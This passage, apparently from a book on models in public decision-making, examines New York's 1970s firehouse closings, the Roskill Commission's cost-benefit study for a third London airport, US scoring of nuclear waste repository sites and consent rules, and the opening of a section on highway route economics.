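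Ignall, Kolesar and Walker (1978), in *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models*, tested the law on seven simulated runs of the Bronx with about 3,500 alarms each. The fit was excellent when they counted the companies available at the moment of each alarm. In a typical run, distance varied with that number to the power −0.501, and the law predicts −0.5. Planners, however, use the long-run average number available. With that average, the best-fitting power for ladder companies in the south Bronx was −0.622, which the team considered close enough. At that power, going from four available companies to three lengthens trips by 20%, compared with 15% under the law. Part of the reason is probably that the average includes moments when almost every company is out, which add more distance than quiet moments save. The law may therefore have understated the effect of closings in places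 where few companies were usually available.

The firehouse siting model was later and more detailed. It calculated the travel time from firehouses to every street alarm box under the current arrangement and a proposed one, then reported averages and maximums. It evaluated plans that people proposed but didn't search for the best one.

The siting model assumed that every company was in its firehouse when an alarm came in. Walker considered this reasonable where an average company is available at least 90% of the time. A company with 8,000 alarms a year would be out 23% of the time even if each took only fifteen minutes. Walker (1974), in *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems*, had noted that Brooklyn sometimes had 20 or 25 alarms in progress on a summer evening, while nearby Yonkers had two at once less than 2% of the time. The assumption therefore suited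 Yonkers much better than it suited the busiest parts of New York. The square-root law doesn't have this flaw, because it subtracts the busy companies.

### What the city closed

In November 1972 the Fire Department disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others. The square-root law was the main model behind the decision. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975) credits that month's changes with saving over $5 million a year, cutting workloads and distributing companies more equitably. The changes included "adaptive response", under which the department initially sent fewer companies to alarms that seemed less likely to be serious. However, the urban epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace report in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017) that the affected companies served crowded, poor, minority neighbourhoods with many fires, such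 as Brownsville in Brooklyn and the South Bronx.

The city then ran into a budget crisis, and the mayor's office asked for more closings. For the cuts of December 1974 and June 1975, the department used the Parametric Allocation Model to choose which regions would lose companies. The model combines the square-root law with a setting for the planner's priorities. A setting of 0 equalizes average travel times between regions, a setting of 1 minimizes the average travel time to all incidents, and high settings equalize workloads. From 1975 the department also used the siting model to choose which companies to close within a region. According to the Wallaces, the department closed the company whose removal left the lowest average travel time.

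Green and Kolesar report that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of those companies. The Wallaces count 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975, according to Thomson (2012) in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*. The two counts cover different periods and may treat moved and reopened companies differently. The Wallaces also say that the city reopened only companies closed after 1974, mostly in racially integrated neighbourhoods with enough political influence to fight back.

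### The case against the models

The Wallaces' basic objection was that response time was a poor proxy, and they wanted the city to judge its fire service by deaths, injuries and burnt buildings instead. The modellers knew about this gap. Carter and Ignall discussed it in 1970, and the 1975 paper, in a passage that Thomson quotes, presumed that faster responses save lives and property "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". Knowing the direction of the effect may be enough to choose between two sites that cost the same. But closing a company saves money and lengthens response times, so judging that decision requires knowing how much harm the extra minutes cause.

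In 1972 or 1973 Edward Ignall proposed comparing the fire department's damage records with the distance to the nearest company. His memo, which the Wallaces quote, lists the obstacles: the records lacked response times and good measures of a fire's size when crews arrived, and some fires grew much faster than others. The Wallaces cite the memo as proof that the staff knew their work was unsound. It seems better evidence that the staff knew what was missing and wanted to measure it, although the city kept closing companies without that measurement.

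The Wallaces also criticize the data on travel times. The team timed about 2,000 responses by fifteen units, with eleven in Lower Manhattan, four in Brooklyn and Queens, and none in the Bronx. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* (1975) reports that traffic and time of day had only minor effects on speed. The Wallaces say the department's own earlier timings had shown the opposite. Walker reports consistent results from several other cities, which supports the general formula but doesn't establish whether it held in the Bronx.

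Another objection is that the analysts compared each district only with others in its hazard class. They sorted the city into seven classes, from valuable commercial property to small wooden houses, and tried to equalize response times within each. A district of crowded tenements could therefore lose a company because it had faster responses than other such districts, even if all of them had too few companies. The Wallaces also think the classes were badly drawn, since one contained Riverdale, Astoria and East Flatbush, which had quite different housing. There is a reasonable case for using classes, because without them an equal-time rule would give tenements and detached houses the same protection. But even with classes, the rule does not account for how often fires happen within each one.

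This matters because cities tend to put more companies where there are more fires. Suppose the busy district in the earlier example has sixteen companies and the quiet one has eight, with six and one of them busy, as before. The average distance is 0.35 miles in the busy district and 0.42 in the quiet one. Under an equalizing rule, the city closes the next company in the busy district, where the average distance rises to 0.37 miles, still shorter than in the quiet district. But this closing adds more than three times as much total travel across all alarms as closing a company in the quiet district, so a planner minimizing total travel would close one there instead.

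Walker had explained the choice openly in 1974. In his hypothetical city with ten companies, minimizing total response time would put eight in the high-fire region and two in the low-fire region, while equal coverage would put five in each. He thought people in the low-fire region, who probably paid more taxes, shouldn't be "so severely penalized for being careful". That is a political judgement about who deserves protection, and it assumes people have few fires because they are careful rather than because they live in better buildings.

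Thomson found the same pattern decades later. She mapped more than 21,000 serious building fires between 2002 and 2010 against the six companies that Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed in 2003 and twenty that the department proposed to close in 2011. Of these 26 companies, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. In census tracts with an above-average number of fires, 22% of residents lived in poverty, compared with 14% elsewhere. Earlier administrations had put companies in the high-fire areas, which made response times there short, so a policy of closing companies where responses were fast undid those decisions.

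The Wallaces' most serious charge is about feedback. They argue that fire had become contagious in poor neighbourhoods, with burnt buildings leading to more fires nearby, landlords walking away from their property, and abandonment spreading from block to block. The models took the alarm rate as an input, so they couldn't represent closings that led to more alarms. The square-root law shows why this would matter. In the busy district with nine companies, the average distance after the closing is 0.64 miles. If alarms then rise by 10%, the distance goes up to 0.71 miles, an increase nearly as large as the one caused by the closing.

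The journalist Joe Flood took the argument to a wider audience in *The Fires* (2010), where he blamed a computer formula, big ideas and the best of intentions. The Wallaces are less charitable and connect the closings to "planned shrinkage", a proposal by the city's housing administrator, Roger Starr, to concentrate service cuts in declining neighbourhoods and speed up their population loss. They also cite a January 1970 memo to President Nixon in which his adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan used Rand's alarm data to portray fires in Black slums as a sign of "social pathology".

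If officials closed firehouses to empty neighbourhoods, the damage wasn't a side effect in the sense used here. Starr's views on urban communities were in print by 1966, but his proposal dates from 1976, after the closings of 1972 and 1974. These documents show what some powerful people thought of the neighbourhoods, but not that the analysts or the fire chiefs chose which companies to close with the aim of emptying them.

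### The modellers' defence

The two sides argued in the journal *Management Science* in 1980. Jan Chaiken, a member of the Rand team, had published a paper there on how other cities were adopting the models. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) paid for the work in those cities. The Wallaces responded with *Rand-HUD Fire Models*, which questioned the professional responsibility and competence of the team and of its field. Chaiken, Ignall, Kolesar and Walker replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the Wallaces were repeating allegations they had made for more than three years, and that Chaiken's paper barely mentioned New York.

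In their retrospective, Green and Kolesar defend the models. By their account, the mayor's office demanded the savings, and the department used the models to find the closings that would do the least harm to fire protection. If the budget required the city to close a certain number of companies, the damage attributable to the models is the difference between the harm from the closings chosen with them and the harm from those officials would otherwise have picked. Walker thought that departments without such tools could only guess. But an official who can tell a hearing that response times will barely change may find it easier to close more companies.

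The team also tried to put resources where the fires were. It noticed early on that the city kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock, although false alarms and real fires both peaked in the evening. It devised several schedules to match staffing to demand, but the firefighters' union defeated them all. A program by Kolesar and Walker did go into use. It suggested how to temporarily move available companies into areas whose own companies were away fighting large fires, and in the worst years dispatchers consulted it many times a day. These ideas addressed the same shortage that the Wallaces describe, so it's hard to argue that the analysts were indifferent to the busiest districts.

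The union and the affected neighbourhoods challenged the closings in court and lost. Green and Kolesar attribute this partly to the strength of the analysis behind the closings. The work also won three professional awards, and HUD official Donna Shalala told critics that independent evaluations had found it to be of high quality. The Wallaces dismiss one such review, by the Urban Institute, as a hatchet job. None of this is direct evidence about fires, since judges and prize committees can find an analysis persuasive without checking what happened afterwards.

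Green and Kolesar concede that many other considerations, "some overtly political", affected which companies closed. They also mention owners who burned their own buildings for the insurance during the economic downturn. As evidence of success, they cite money saved, policies adopted and models still in use, but they give no figures for fire losses before and after the closings. Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, likewise asks what made the project so influential, but a model's influence does not show that it was right about the most important outcomes.

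### Whether the closings caused the destruction

The models, the main closings and the rise in alarms before 1972 are well documented. The number of buildings and lives the city would have lost if it had kept the companies is still disputed.

The Wallaces date the contagious spread of fires to 1968 and say the city knew about contagious abandonment by 1970. The first closings came in November 1972, so they can't have started the process, but they could have made it much worse. The Wallaces hold that they did, and report that nearly every empirical measure of firefighting deteriorated after the cuts.

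A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the closings, because much else changed in the same years. In 1975 the department reduced engine crews from five to four and ladder crews from six to five. By the end of that year it had also reduced the standard first response from three engines to two, and it was replacing old alarm boxes with voice boxes that, according to the Wallaces, attracted false alarms. The city cut rubbish collection and housing inspection, and landlords were abandoning buildings. Comparing neighbourhoods has a different problem, since the ones that lost companies already had more fires than the ones that didn't.

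The role of arson is also unclear. The Wallaces say proven arson never accounted for more than a small share of alarms, even in slums. But arson is hard to prove because fire can destroy the evidence, and alarms are the wrong denominator because they include false alarms and rubbish fires. Later figures from New Haven, Connecticut, suggest arson can make a large difference. Swersey, Goldring and Geyer (1993), in *Improving Fire Department Productivity*, report that building fires there fell from 503 in 1983 to 262 in 1990, and that a drop in arson explained a substantial part of the decline.

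The size of the delays also counts against the strongest claims. By the square-root law, one closing adds seconds to the average response time, which seems too little to ruin a neighbourhood. But the law appears to understate the effect where companies are scarce, and the city made several rounds of cuts on top of smaller crews and smaller first responses. The closings plausibly increased losses in the busiest districts, perhaps seriously. The evidence doesn't establish that they caused the burning of the South Bronx or rule it out, because the measurement that would have helped settle the question is the one Ignall proposed.

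### What later models added

One improvement was to plan for *backup coverage*, meaning that a second company can reach a place quickly if the nearest one is busy. If each company is busy a fraction $q$ of the time, independently of the others, and $k$ companies are within reach, the chance that at least one is free is $1-q^k$. Mark Daskin based an ambulance-siting model on this formula in 1983.

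| Companies within reach | Each busy 5% of the time | Each busy 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | 99.75% | 84% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 94% |

When one of three companies closes, the quiet area loses a quarter of a percentage point and the busy one loses about ten points. A model that measures only the distance to the nearest firehouse does not show this difference.

Fire companies are not available independently of one another, because a large fire occupies several neighbouring companies at once. Ignall and colleagues had seen this effect in their simulations. In one south Bronx run, ladder companies were available 74% of the time. If their availability had been independent, two would have been free for 54% of alarms, but the simulated department sent two to only 42.5%.

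The hypercube model, which Richard Larson developed in the 1970s, deals with availability more thoroughly. It lists every combination of busy and free units, works out how often each occurs, and uses those frequencies to calculate every unit's workload and the travel time to every location. Fifteen units have 32,768 combinations, so planners use approximations for larger fleets. The model also lets them compare workloads and reject a plan that overloads one crew. It normally assumes that one unit goes to each call, which suits ambulances better than fires.

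Police planners could set service standards as hard constraints. Rand's Patrol Car Allocation Model finds the smallest number of cars that meets a standard, such as keeping the share of calls that have to wait below 20%. After New York cut its patrol force in the late 1970s, the police found that the model was seriously underestimating delays because over 30% of calls needed more than one car. Linda Green then developed a version that allowed for this. The police caught the error because they compared predicted delays with real ones, which is much easier than comparing predicted response times with fire deaths.

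A New Haven study shows how far practice had improved by the 1990s. Swersey and colleagues used the old siting model, but first checked that its assumption held, since the city's busiest fire company was out only 4.5% of the time. They calculated that closing one company, Engine 9, would add less than five seconds to the citywide average, and called that figure misleading. In the area that would lose its nearest engine, the delay would be about 45 seconds and would affect around two serious fires a year. They estimated that the second engine to arrive would be delayed by a similar amount at about eight serious fires a year. They found only one published attempt to compare the importance of the first and second engines, and it relied on interviews with a single New York fire officer.

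The consultants noticed that medical calls had risen from about 10,000 to 16,000 a year while building fires fell, and proposed pairing medical crews with fire crews so that the same people could answer both kinds of call. New Haven adopted this plan in 1991 instead of closing Engine 9. The plan saved nearly 10% of the firefighting budget and made medical responses faster, but slightly reduced fire protection. Even a better siting model would not have produced this plan, because the original question was which fire company to close.

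Later versions of a model can also lose earlier improvements. Green and Kolesar found that the updated siting model New York used to support the closings of 2003 no longer weighted response times by how often each place had fires, so an alarm box with one fire a year counted as much as a box with fifty. The department's staff didn't understand the old code well enough to restore the feature and made rough adjustments by hand.

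Backup coverage and workload limits address the complaint that the models ignored busy companies, but they do much less to address the rest of the critique. Swersey and colleagues still had to use travel time as a proxy, because studies of the value of a minute saved had produced no valid general result. All these models also take the number of calls as given, so they leave out the feedback the Wallaces describe.

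## Case records: the third London airport and the US nuclear waste repository

The analysts who modelled New York's fire service left deaths and burnt buildings out of their objective because nobody had measured how closings affected them. One remedy is to price or score every important effect before choosing, as two large public inquiries tried to do. A British commission priced the effects of building London's third airport at four sites, and the US Department of Energy scored five places to bury nuclear waste. Both calculations were unusually thorough, but neither the commission's airport nor the department's repository exists.

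### How the Roskill Commission chose Cublington

The British government appointed the Commission on the Third London Airport in 1968, after local opposition and a revolt in Parliament had blocked a larger airport at Stansted. The judge Eustace Roskill chaired it. Ministers asked when London would need a four-runway airport and where to put it. The Commission started with 78 sites, cut them to 29 and then studied four in detail. Cublington, Thurleigh and Nuthampstead were inland. Foulness was on the Essex coast, where engineers would reclaim land from the sea at Maplin Sands. *Maplin*, Needham's history of the Foulness project, reports that Foulness came thirteenth on the long list and reached the shortlist only because one member, the planner Colin Buchanan, insisted. Stansted had come ninth and missed the shortlist.

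The research team estimated what each site would cost everyone affected, including airlines, passengers and neighbours. The site with the lowest total would be the best. According to the writer David Boyle, the team made 25 separate calculations and added them up only at the end, to keep judgement out of the result. Boyle tells the story in *Heathrow* (2015) as a warning about a later runway inquiry.

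Foulness was the most expensive site. In the Commons debate on the report, the MP Stephen Hastings put Cublington's cost advantage over Foulness at between £167 million and £197 million, depending on whether a lower or higher value was used for travellers' time (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1971). At the higher value, passengers' travel costs were £207 million greater for Foulness, more than the total difference between the sites. Foulness also cost about £14 million more in airport construction and £23 million more in railways. Cublington was more expensive on several smaller items, such as £29 million for moving defence establishments.

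Lord Silkin, a former planning minister, gave different figures in the Lords (Hansard, 1971). He said Foulness would cost £100 million more, including £71 million in costs to travellers. He compared the £100 million with a total of £5,400 million for the whole scheme and a margin of error of about £50 million. In both men's figures, travel is the largest part of the extra cost.

That seemed absurd to Lord Molson, who chaired the Council for the Protection of Rural England. He pointed out that Foulness was only eight miles further from King's Cross station than Cublington was, and five minutes longer by train (Hansard (1971)). But if 40 million journeys a year each cost an extra ten pence, the total would be £4 million a year, or nearly £38 million over 30 years when discounted at 10%. Many passengers would also lose more than five minutes, because Foulness was on the far side of London for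 anyone coming from the Midlands or the west.

The arithmetic is sound, but it treats £38 million in ten-pence losses as equal to £38 million lost by a few thousand families. Losing ten pence doesn't change anyone's life the way losing a home and a village does. The fire-station models had the same averaging problem, but here the analysts had counted the losers and priced their losses. Silkin's objection that travellers' costs weren't public spending is weak, since the analysis was meant to cover costs to society, whoever paid them. He had a stronger case in asking for the same treatment of residents, many of whom would live with severe noise and receive no compensation under the law at the time. In his letter to the minister, in Hansard (1970), Roskill recommended paying people in the areas with the worst noise as well as those who lost land.

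### Noise and the church at Stewkley

The team valued noise by its effect on house prices. This method gives a low total where few people live, however quiet the place was before. Heathrow's noise already affected about 700,000 households, roughly 24 times as many as an airport at Cublington would have affected. The method therefore made open countryside look like a good place for an airport, but most of the Commission's critics thought it was a bad one.

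The best-known item in the inquiry is the Norman church at Stewkley, which stood in the way of the Cublington runways. According to a popular story, the Commission valued the church at £51,000, the amount of its fire insurance. Boyle says somebody on the team suggested the insurance value as a joke, everyone laughed, and the story reached the press, but cites no document for this.

The Commission treated the church differently in its published reasons. In extracts printed in Action Forum (1971), it called the loss of the church a harsh sacrifice, noted that the building could be moved, and weighed the sacrifice against Cublington's advantages without pricing it. In another passage, which Lord Beswick quoted in the Lords (Hansard, 1971), the Commission doubted that later generations would thank it more for saving Stewkley Church than for saving the Essex coast and the dark-bellied Brent goose.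 Peter Walker, the environment secretary, told the Commons that the Commission had found it almost impossible to value environmental quality in money. The insurance story may be true as an anecdote about the team, but it is poor evidence of how the Commission reached its decision.

The church's insurance value couldn't have affected the result, because on Silkin's totals the church would have had to be worth almost 2,000 times that much to close the gap between the sites. Insurance value was also the wrong measure, since fire insurance pays for a new building and can't replace a Norman one. More importantly, a large loss without a price was weighed against a total that looked exact.

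### Buchanan's dissent and other objections

Six of the seven members recommended Cublington. Buchanan agreed with them about the timing but chose Foulness, and called an inland airport an environmental disaster. Molson told the Lords that the project would require a flattened area five miles long and two and a half miles wide, 65,000 workers, and a new town of about 275,000 people. It would occupy countryside between London and Birmingham that governments had kept open for thirty years. The MP David Renton added that noise might diminish as aircraft improved, but that land could not be recovered once it was built on.

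Buchanan distrusted the method as well as the answer. He wrote that as the team found ever more ingenious ways around each difficulty, he feared being "trapped in a process which I did not fully understand". A commissioner who accepts each of 25 calculations separately may find it hard to reject their sum, even if it seems plainly wrong to him. Buchanan's unease was a reason to look for what the calculations had left out, though it doesn't show that the sum was wrong.

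According to Lord Dowding, the analysis left out regional planning effects. Buchanan thought an airport at Foulness would bring work to the poor districts of east London and south Essex, but the research team said it couldn't quantify that benefit. Dowding had seen one estimate that would cut Foulness's disadvantage by £100 million, which would remove the whole gap on Silkin's figures and about half of it on the higher of Hastings's. The estimate may have been too generous, but the omission was still large for a calculation meant to include everything.

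Some critics rejected the whole exercise. According to *Cost‑Benefit Analysis in Transport*, the planning professor Peter Self called it "nonsense on stilts" in 1970, and the economist Alan Williams defended cost-benefit analysis against him in 1973. Self couldn't understand why intelligent people accepted what he called trial by quantification. Lord Greenwood, who had been in the government that set up the inquiry, read out a journalist's complaint that it added apples to pears and gave the answer in oranges.

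The usual reply is that anyone choosing between the sites has to make the same comparison, whether or not they write it down. As with the communities' land-use plan, the extra £100 million shows how much Foulness's unpriced advantages would have to be worth to justify choosing it, but it doesn't show that they were worth less.

Anthony Crosland, the minister who had appointed the Commission, made what now looks like the best criticism of its work. He said it had chosen its shortlist before asking when London would need the runways, and so had considered only sites with room for four. By the Commission's own forecasts, none of the four shortlisted sites would need a third runway until 1995, and three of them would not need a fourth until 2002. Crosland took some of the blame, because his terms of reference had mentioned four runways. The four-runway requirement was a hard constraint whose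 cost nobody had estimated, and it removed every smaller site from the search before the cost calculations began.

### The Commission's defence

The Commission described its task as balancing advantages and disadvantages, and did not say that the numbers had settled the matter. Its published reasons state that the needs of air travellers should not have decisive weight, and that the person on the ground is the victim of the travellers' noise. The economist John Kay takes the same view in *London's new airport held to ransom by folly* (Kay, 2012), saying that the Commission used the analysis to organize the evidence, not to make the decision. He thinks Cublington was almost certainly the right answer in 1971.

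The Commission also looked at indirect effects that many of its opponents had missed. An airport at Cublington would end flights from nearby Luton. If the government built at Foulness instead, Luton would keep growing, and noise from the two airports together would affect more households than noise from Cublington alone. Roads to Foulness would run through crowded suburbs, and Crosland said that once these were counted, Foulness would destroy more homes than Cublington. Silkin told the Lords that an airport built over the sea needn't destroy a single building, which was true of the airport itself but left out the roads.

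The National Farmers' Union and the landowners' association wanted a coastal site to protect agriculture. They suggested Professor Wibberley as an expert witness, but he concluded that Cublington would cause the least agricultural loss of the four sites.

The main argument against Foulness was that it might fail as an airport. The Commission expected about 12 million fewer passenger journeys there in 1991 than at Cublington or Thurleigh, and 30 million fewer by 2000. It feared that airlines would stay at Heathrow and Gatwick, so people living near those airports would get no relief and taxpayers would have to cover the losses. Molson replied that the government could order airlines to move, which the Commission had assumed it wouldn't do. An optimizer that treats current behaviour as fixed will often favour the site that suits that behaviour. Ordering airlines to move might have made Foulness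 busier, although passengers would have been noticeably worse off.

### Foulness chosen and abandoned

Parliament had largely made up its mind before the debate. More than 200 MPs had signed a motion against any inland site, some of them before the full report appeared. The group opposing Cublington had grown from seven members to over 60,000 and raised about £55,000. Foulness had a smaller population and fewer people defending it. Greenwood warned the Lords against sparing a site because its residents were professional, middle-class people who knew how to use the press.

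Treasury officials preferred Cublington, then Thurleigh, and ranked Foulness third, ahead only of postponing the decision. Edward Heath, the prime minister, thought the damage from an inland airport would be "so outrageous" that it must outweigh any small financial advantage. According to slides for a talk by Needham, a committee of ministers also saw no chance that Parliament would approve Cublington. The Cabinet chose Foulness on 25 March 1971, and the government announced the choice in April.

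The new plan's drawbacks then became clear. The airport needed a new town the size of Coventry and a six-lane motorway through south Essex. The army had a firing range next to the site, and officials looked at 85 more places for a replacement range without finding one. In 1973 the Civil Aviation Authority forecast that existing runways around London could handle all the flights expected in 1980. The oil crisis, a miners' strike and a change of government followed. Crosland, by now environment secretary, halted spending in March 1974, and the government abandoned the project on 18 July. By then its estimated cost was £650 million, more than twice that of the next alternative.

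The figures for 1980 support Crosland's criticism. The Commission had forecast 56.6 million passengers at London's airports that year, and Needham gives the actual number as 40 million. Its longer-term forecast was closer. Kay says it speculated about 100 million passengers by the end of the century, and the number was 115 million. But aircraft had become larger. The aviation authority raised the Commission's estimate of 162 passengers per aircraft to 225, which means 28% fewer flights for the same number of passengers. The government eventually expanded Stansted instead, a site the Commission had dropped before calculating costs in detail.

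Pricing had therefore helped by showing how much the travellers' side of the argument was worth and by exposing the noise at Luton. But it couldn't correct the question being asked, and it gave the people of Cublington no way to refuse the airport except through politics, which worked for them because there were many of them and they had money.

### Scoring sites for nuclear waste

The US Department of Energy used scores where the Commission had used prices. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 told it to nominate at least five sites for a deep underground repository and recommend three of them for detailed study. The department's first attempts at ranking drew criticism for their crude methods, so in 1986 it carried out a *multiattribute utility analysis*. In simplified form, each site gets the score

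$$U=\sum_i k_i\,u_i(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the site's performance on attribute $i$, $u_i$ converts that performance to a common scale, and $k_i$ is the weight. The method allows for uncertainty by averaging the score over possible outcomes.

Fourteen attributes covered the period before the repository closed. Eight counted deaths among workers and the public, from radiation and from ordinary accidents, at the site and during transport. The other six covered damage to scenery, archaeological remains and wildlife; social and economic disruption; and the costs of the repository and of transport. Two more covered radioactive releases after closure, one for the first 10,000 years and one for the following 90,000.

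| Site | Rock | Overall rank | Recommended for study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Volcanic tuff | 1 | Yes |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | 2 | No |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | 3 | Yes |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | 4 | No |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt | 5 | Yes |

The experts expected all five sites to contain the waste well, so the scores for the period after closure were high and close together. The ranking therefore depended mostly on construction cost, which the department put at about $7.5 billion for Yucca Mountain and $12.9 billion for Hanford. This may be reasonable, since an attribute on which every site does equally well shouldn't affect the choice. But the ranking was only as reliable as the judgement that the sites would do equally well, which the underground studies were meant to test.

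The department then recommended the sites ranked first, third and fifth. It explained that it wanted different kinds of rock, in case one kind turned out to be unsuitable. That argument is reasonable. If a hidden flaw ruled out salt, two salt sites would fail together, so the best three sites to investigate need not be the three with the highest scores.

Still, the three highest-scoring sites already included two kinds of rock. If Yucca Mountain's tuff had a 20% chance of proving unsuitable and salt had an independent 10% chance, there would be only a 2% chance that both failed. Only then would Hanford's different rock be essential. The department would have had to show that this protection was worth studying the site with the lowest score. Because it made this judgement outside the model, critics suspected that the choice was political. Publishing the scores at least let everyone see that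 the department had not followed the ranking.

None of the sixteen attributes measured whether the state or the nearby communities would accept a repository. Social disruption was on the list, but people in a town can expect new jobs and little disruption and still oppose the site. The Act dealt with consent separately, by letting a state veto the site and both houses of Congress override the veto. The day it announced the three western sites, the department also suspended its search for a second repository, which had covered eastern states. Many westerners concluded that the choice had never been purely technical.

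### Yucca Mountain

In 1987 Congress stopped the comparison of sites and told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain. Nevada had few votes in Congress, and its politicians named the law the "Screw Nevada" bill. Congress could defend its choice because Yucca Mountain had the highest score in the department's analysis, but the department had compared the sites before anyone had studied them underground.

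President George W. Bush approved the site in 2002. Nevada's governor vetoed it in April, and Congress overrode him in July. The department applied for a licence in 2008. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application two years later, and Congress stopped paying for the project. A court then ordered the nuclear regulator to continue its review with the money it had left. In 2015 the regulator's staff found that the proposal met most of the safety requirements but failed others because the department lacked rights to land and water, which it couldn't easily get with the state against it. By then the federal government had spent around $15 billion.

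Yucca Mountain has no licence and holds no waste. About 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel remain in storage, mostly at the power plants that produced it. Nevada's opposition, which none of the sixteen attributes measured, did more to decide the outcome than the cost differences that produced the ranking.

### Consent as a hard constraint

A presidential commission concluded in 2012 that the United States should look for willing hosts. A planner could instead add "public acceptance" to the scores as a seventeenth attribute, but then a sufficiently cheap site could still win against the wishes of everyone nearby. Under a consent rule, the planner chooses the best site $s$ only from those that satisfy

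$$a_j(s)=1\quad\text{for every } j\in J(s),$$

where $a_j(s)$ is 1 if party $j$ agrees, and $J(s)$ is the set of parties whose agreement the rule requires.

Finland's law gives the host municipality a veto. The council of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power station, voted in favour in 2000, and the waste company Posiva built its repository there. In Sweden, voters in the northern municipalities of Storuman and Malå rejected further studies in the 1990s, and the waste company SKB left. SKB then compared two municipalities with nuclear plants, chose Forsmark in Östhammar in 2009, and won the council's approval in 2020. Construction began in 2025. Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities to come forward in 2010, and 22 areas did. In 2024 it selected a site in north-western Ontario, after the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation both agreed to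 continue with the process.

These cases show that some communities will agree to be hosts, though mostly those that already live with nuclear plants or have years to ask questions. Even so, Swedish law lets the national government override a municipality's refusal in exceptional cases if no other suitable site exists. The right to withdraw before construction also matters, because it lets a community learn about a project without committing to host it.

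American policy has moved only partly toward seeking volunteer hosts. In 2023 the Department of Energy gave $26 million to groups that would talk with communities about hosting temporary storage. In January 2026 it invited states to express interest in "nuclear lifecycle innovation campuses", which could combine fuel production, reprocessing and waste disposal. But the 1987 law names Yucca Mountain as the only candidate for the first permanent repository, so Congress would have to change the law before a volunteer elsewhere could host it.

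Payment is the most awkward part of a consent rule. Hosts take on a burden for everyone else, so it seems fair to pay them. But a poor community is likely to accept less money than a rich one, so a developer who wants consent at the lowest cost will look for poor communities, and the rule will protect those that can afford to refuse. Sweden's waste company reduced this pressure by agreeing to fund local development in both of its final candidates and to give about three-quarters of the money to the one it didn't choose, so that neither had to win the repository to benefit. A rule could also set the payment before the search starts, or offer independent advice to every candidate.

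The other difficulty is deciding who belongs in $J(s)$. In the 1990s the Skull Valley Band of Goshute, a small tribe in Utah, agreed to lease land for storing spent fuel. Some of its members objected, and the state fought the plan for years. The project had a federal licence by 2006 but never opened. The site had consent only if $J(s)$ includes the band's leaders but not the state. In Canada, Eagle Lake First Nation went to court because the waste organization had not treated it as a host, although the First Nation says the site is on its territory. Towns along the transport routes could make a similar claim. Adding parties to $J(s)$ protects more people but makes it more likely that no site is left.

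If no site is left, the waste stays where it is. The people who live near today's storage sites never agreed to keep it indefinitely, and a rule that requires only the new host's consent gives their interests no weight. A consent rule therefore needs a deadline or a fallback, and those residents should have a say in choosing it.

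## Historical and statistical evidence on urban highway routes

People in the path of an American urban highway in the 1950s had no veto like Eurajoki's. The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 funded 41,000 miles of interstate highway. *Freeway Revolts!* (Brinkman and Lin, 2022) quotes the historian Raymond Mohl's finding that engineers at first "had complete control over freeway route locations". They built highways in so many cities that the evidence includes statistics as well as case records. Some of the people with influence over routes wanted the neighbourhoods gone, a complication that is much harder to dismiss here than in New York's fire closings.

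### The benefit ratio

Engineers compared routes with a method from a 1952 manual by the American Association of State Highway Officials (AASHO). Winfrey, in *Concepts and Applications of Engineering Economy in the Highway Field*, called it the standard pattern for state highway departments. To compare route 1 with a cheaper route 0, they calculated

$$\text{benefit ratio}=\frac{U_0-U_1}{H_1-H_0},$$

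where $U$ is the yearly cost to road users, mainly in vehicle running costs and time, and $H$ is the yearly cost of the highway. If the ratio is above 1, the dearer route saves drivers more than it adds to the cost of the road.

In Winfrey's hypothetical example, plan B costs $12,200 a year more than plan C and saves drivers $15,000, a ratio of 1.23, so B is better. Plan A costs another $20,300 and saves only $5,000 more, a ratio of 0.25, so the engineers stop at B. By working down the list this way, they find the plan with the lowest $U+H$.

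Residents affected this sum only through the price of their property. In the discussion of Rothrock in *Cost Elements in Economic Analysis of Highway Programming, Location and Design*, Winfrey listed what analysts included in the cost of land for a road: the land, damage to the rest of a divided property, and the buildings the state bought and tore down. A tenant's loss added nothing to $H$, and neither did noise beside a house that the road narrowly missed.

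Suppose two highway routes serve drivers equally well and cost the same to build, apart from the land. One crosses a crowded, poor district and the other a prosperous one.

| | Poor district | Prosperous district |
|---|---|---|
| Homes taken | 1,000 | 250 |
| Price per home | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost to the highway department | $4 million | $5 million |
| Uncompensated loss, at $2,000 per household | $2 million | $0.5 million |
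| Full cost | $6 million | $5.5 million |

The department saves a million dollars by routing the highway through the poor district, although the other route would cost society less. Low property prices, crowded housing and losses that the state doesn't pay for are enough to produce this result.

The benefit ratio pulled routes towards cheap land less strongly than a tight construction budget would have, because analysts spread the cost of land over more years than the cost of pavement. Rothrock reports that they generally used 100 years for land and 20 for pavement. At 3% interest, a million dollars of land then adds about $32,000 to the yearly cost, while a million dollars of pavement adds about $67,000.

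The engineers knew that the ratio left things out. Winfrey wanted analysts to exclude anything they couldn't reliably price, and officials to weigh community values separately at the end. This division of labour would have been defensible if analysts had applied it evenly, but many priced drivers' comfort and convenience while seldom estimating what a neighbourhood was worth. Winfrey said the prices for comfort and convenience rested entirely on assumption. In his example of a road moved out of a city, half a cent per mile for comfort came to $96,618 a year, nearly three times the saving in vehicle costs.

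In *A Critique of Some Recent Economic Studies Comparing Alternate Highway Locations*, Grant and Oglesby reviewed some 85 route comparisons from 35 states, nearly all for interstates. The benefits in these comparisons were largely or entirely savings to road users. Some reports discussed the effects on everyone else very well, though usually without numbers. Others ignored those effects completely, even where an outsider could guess that they mattered.

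### How much the calculation decided

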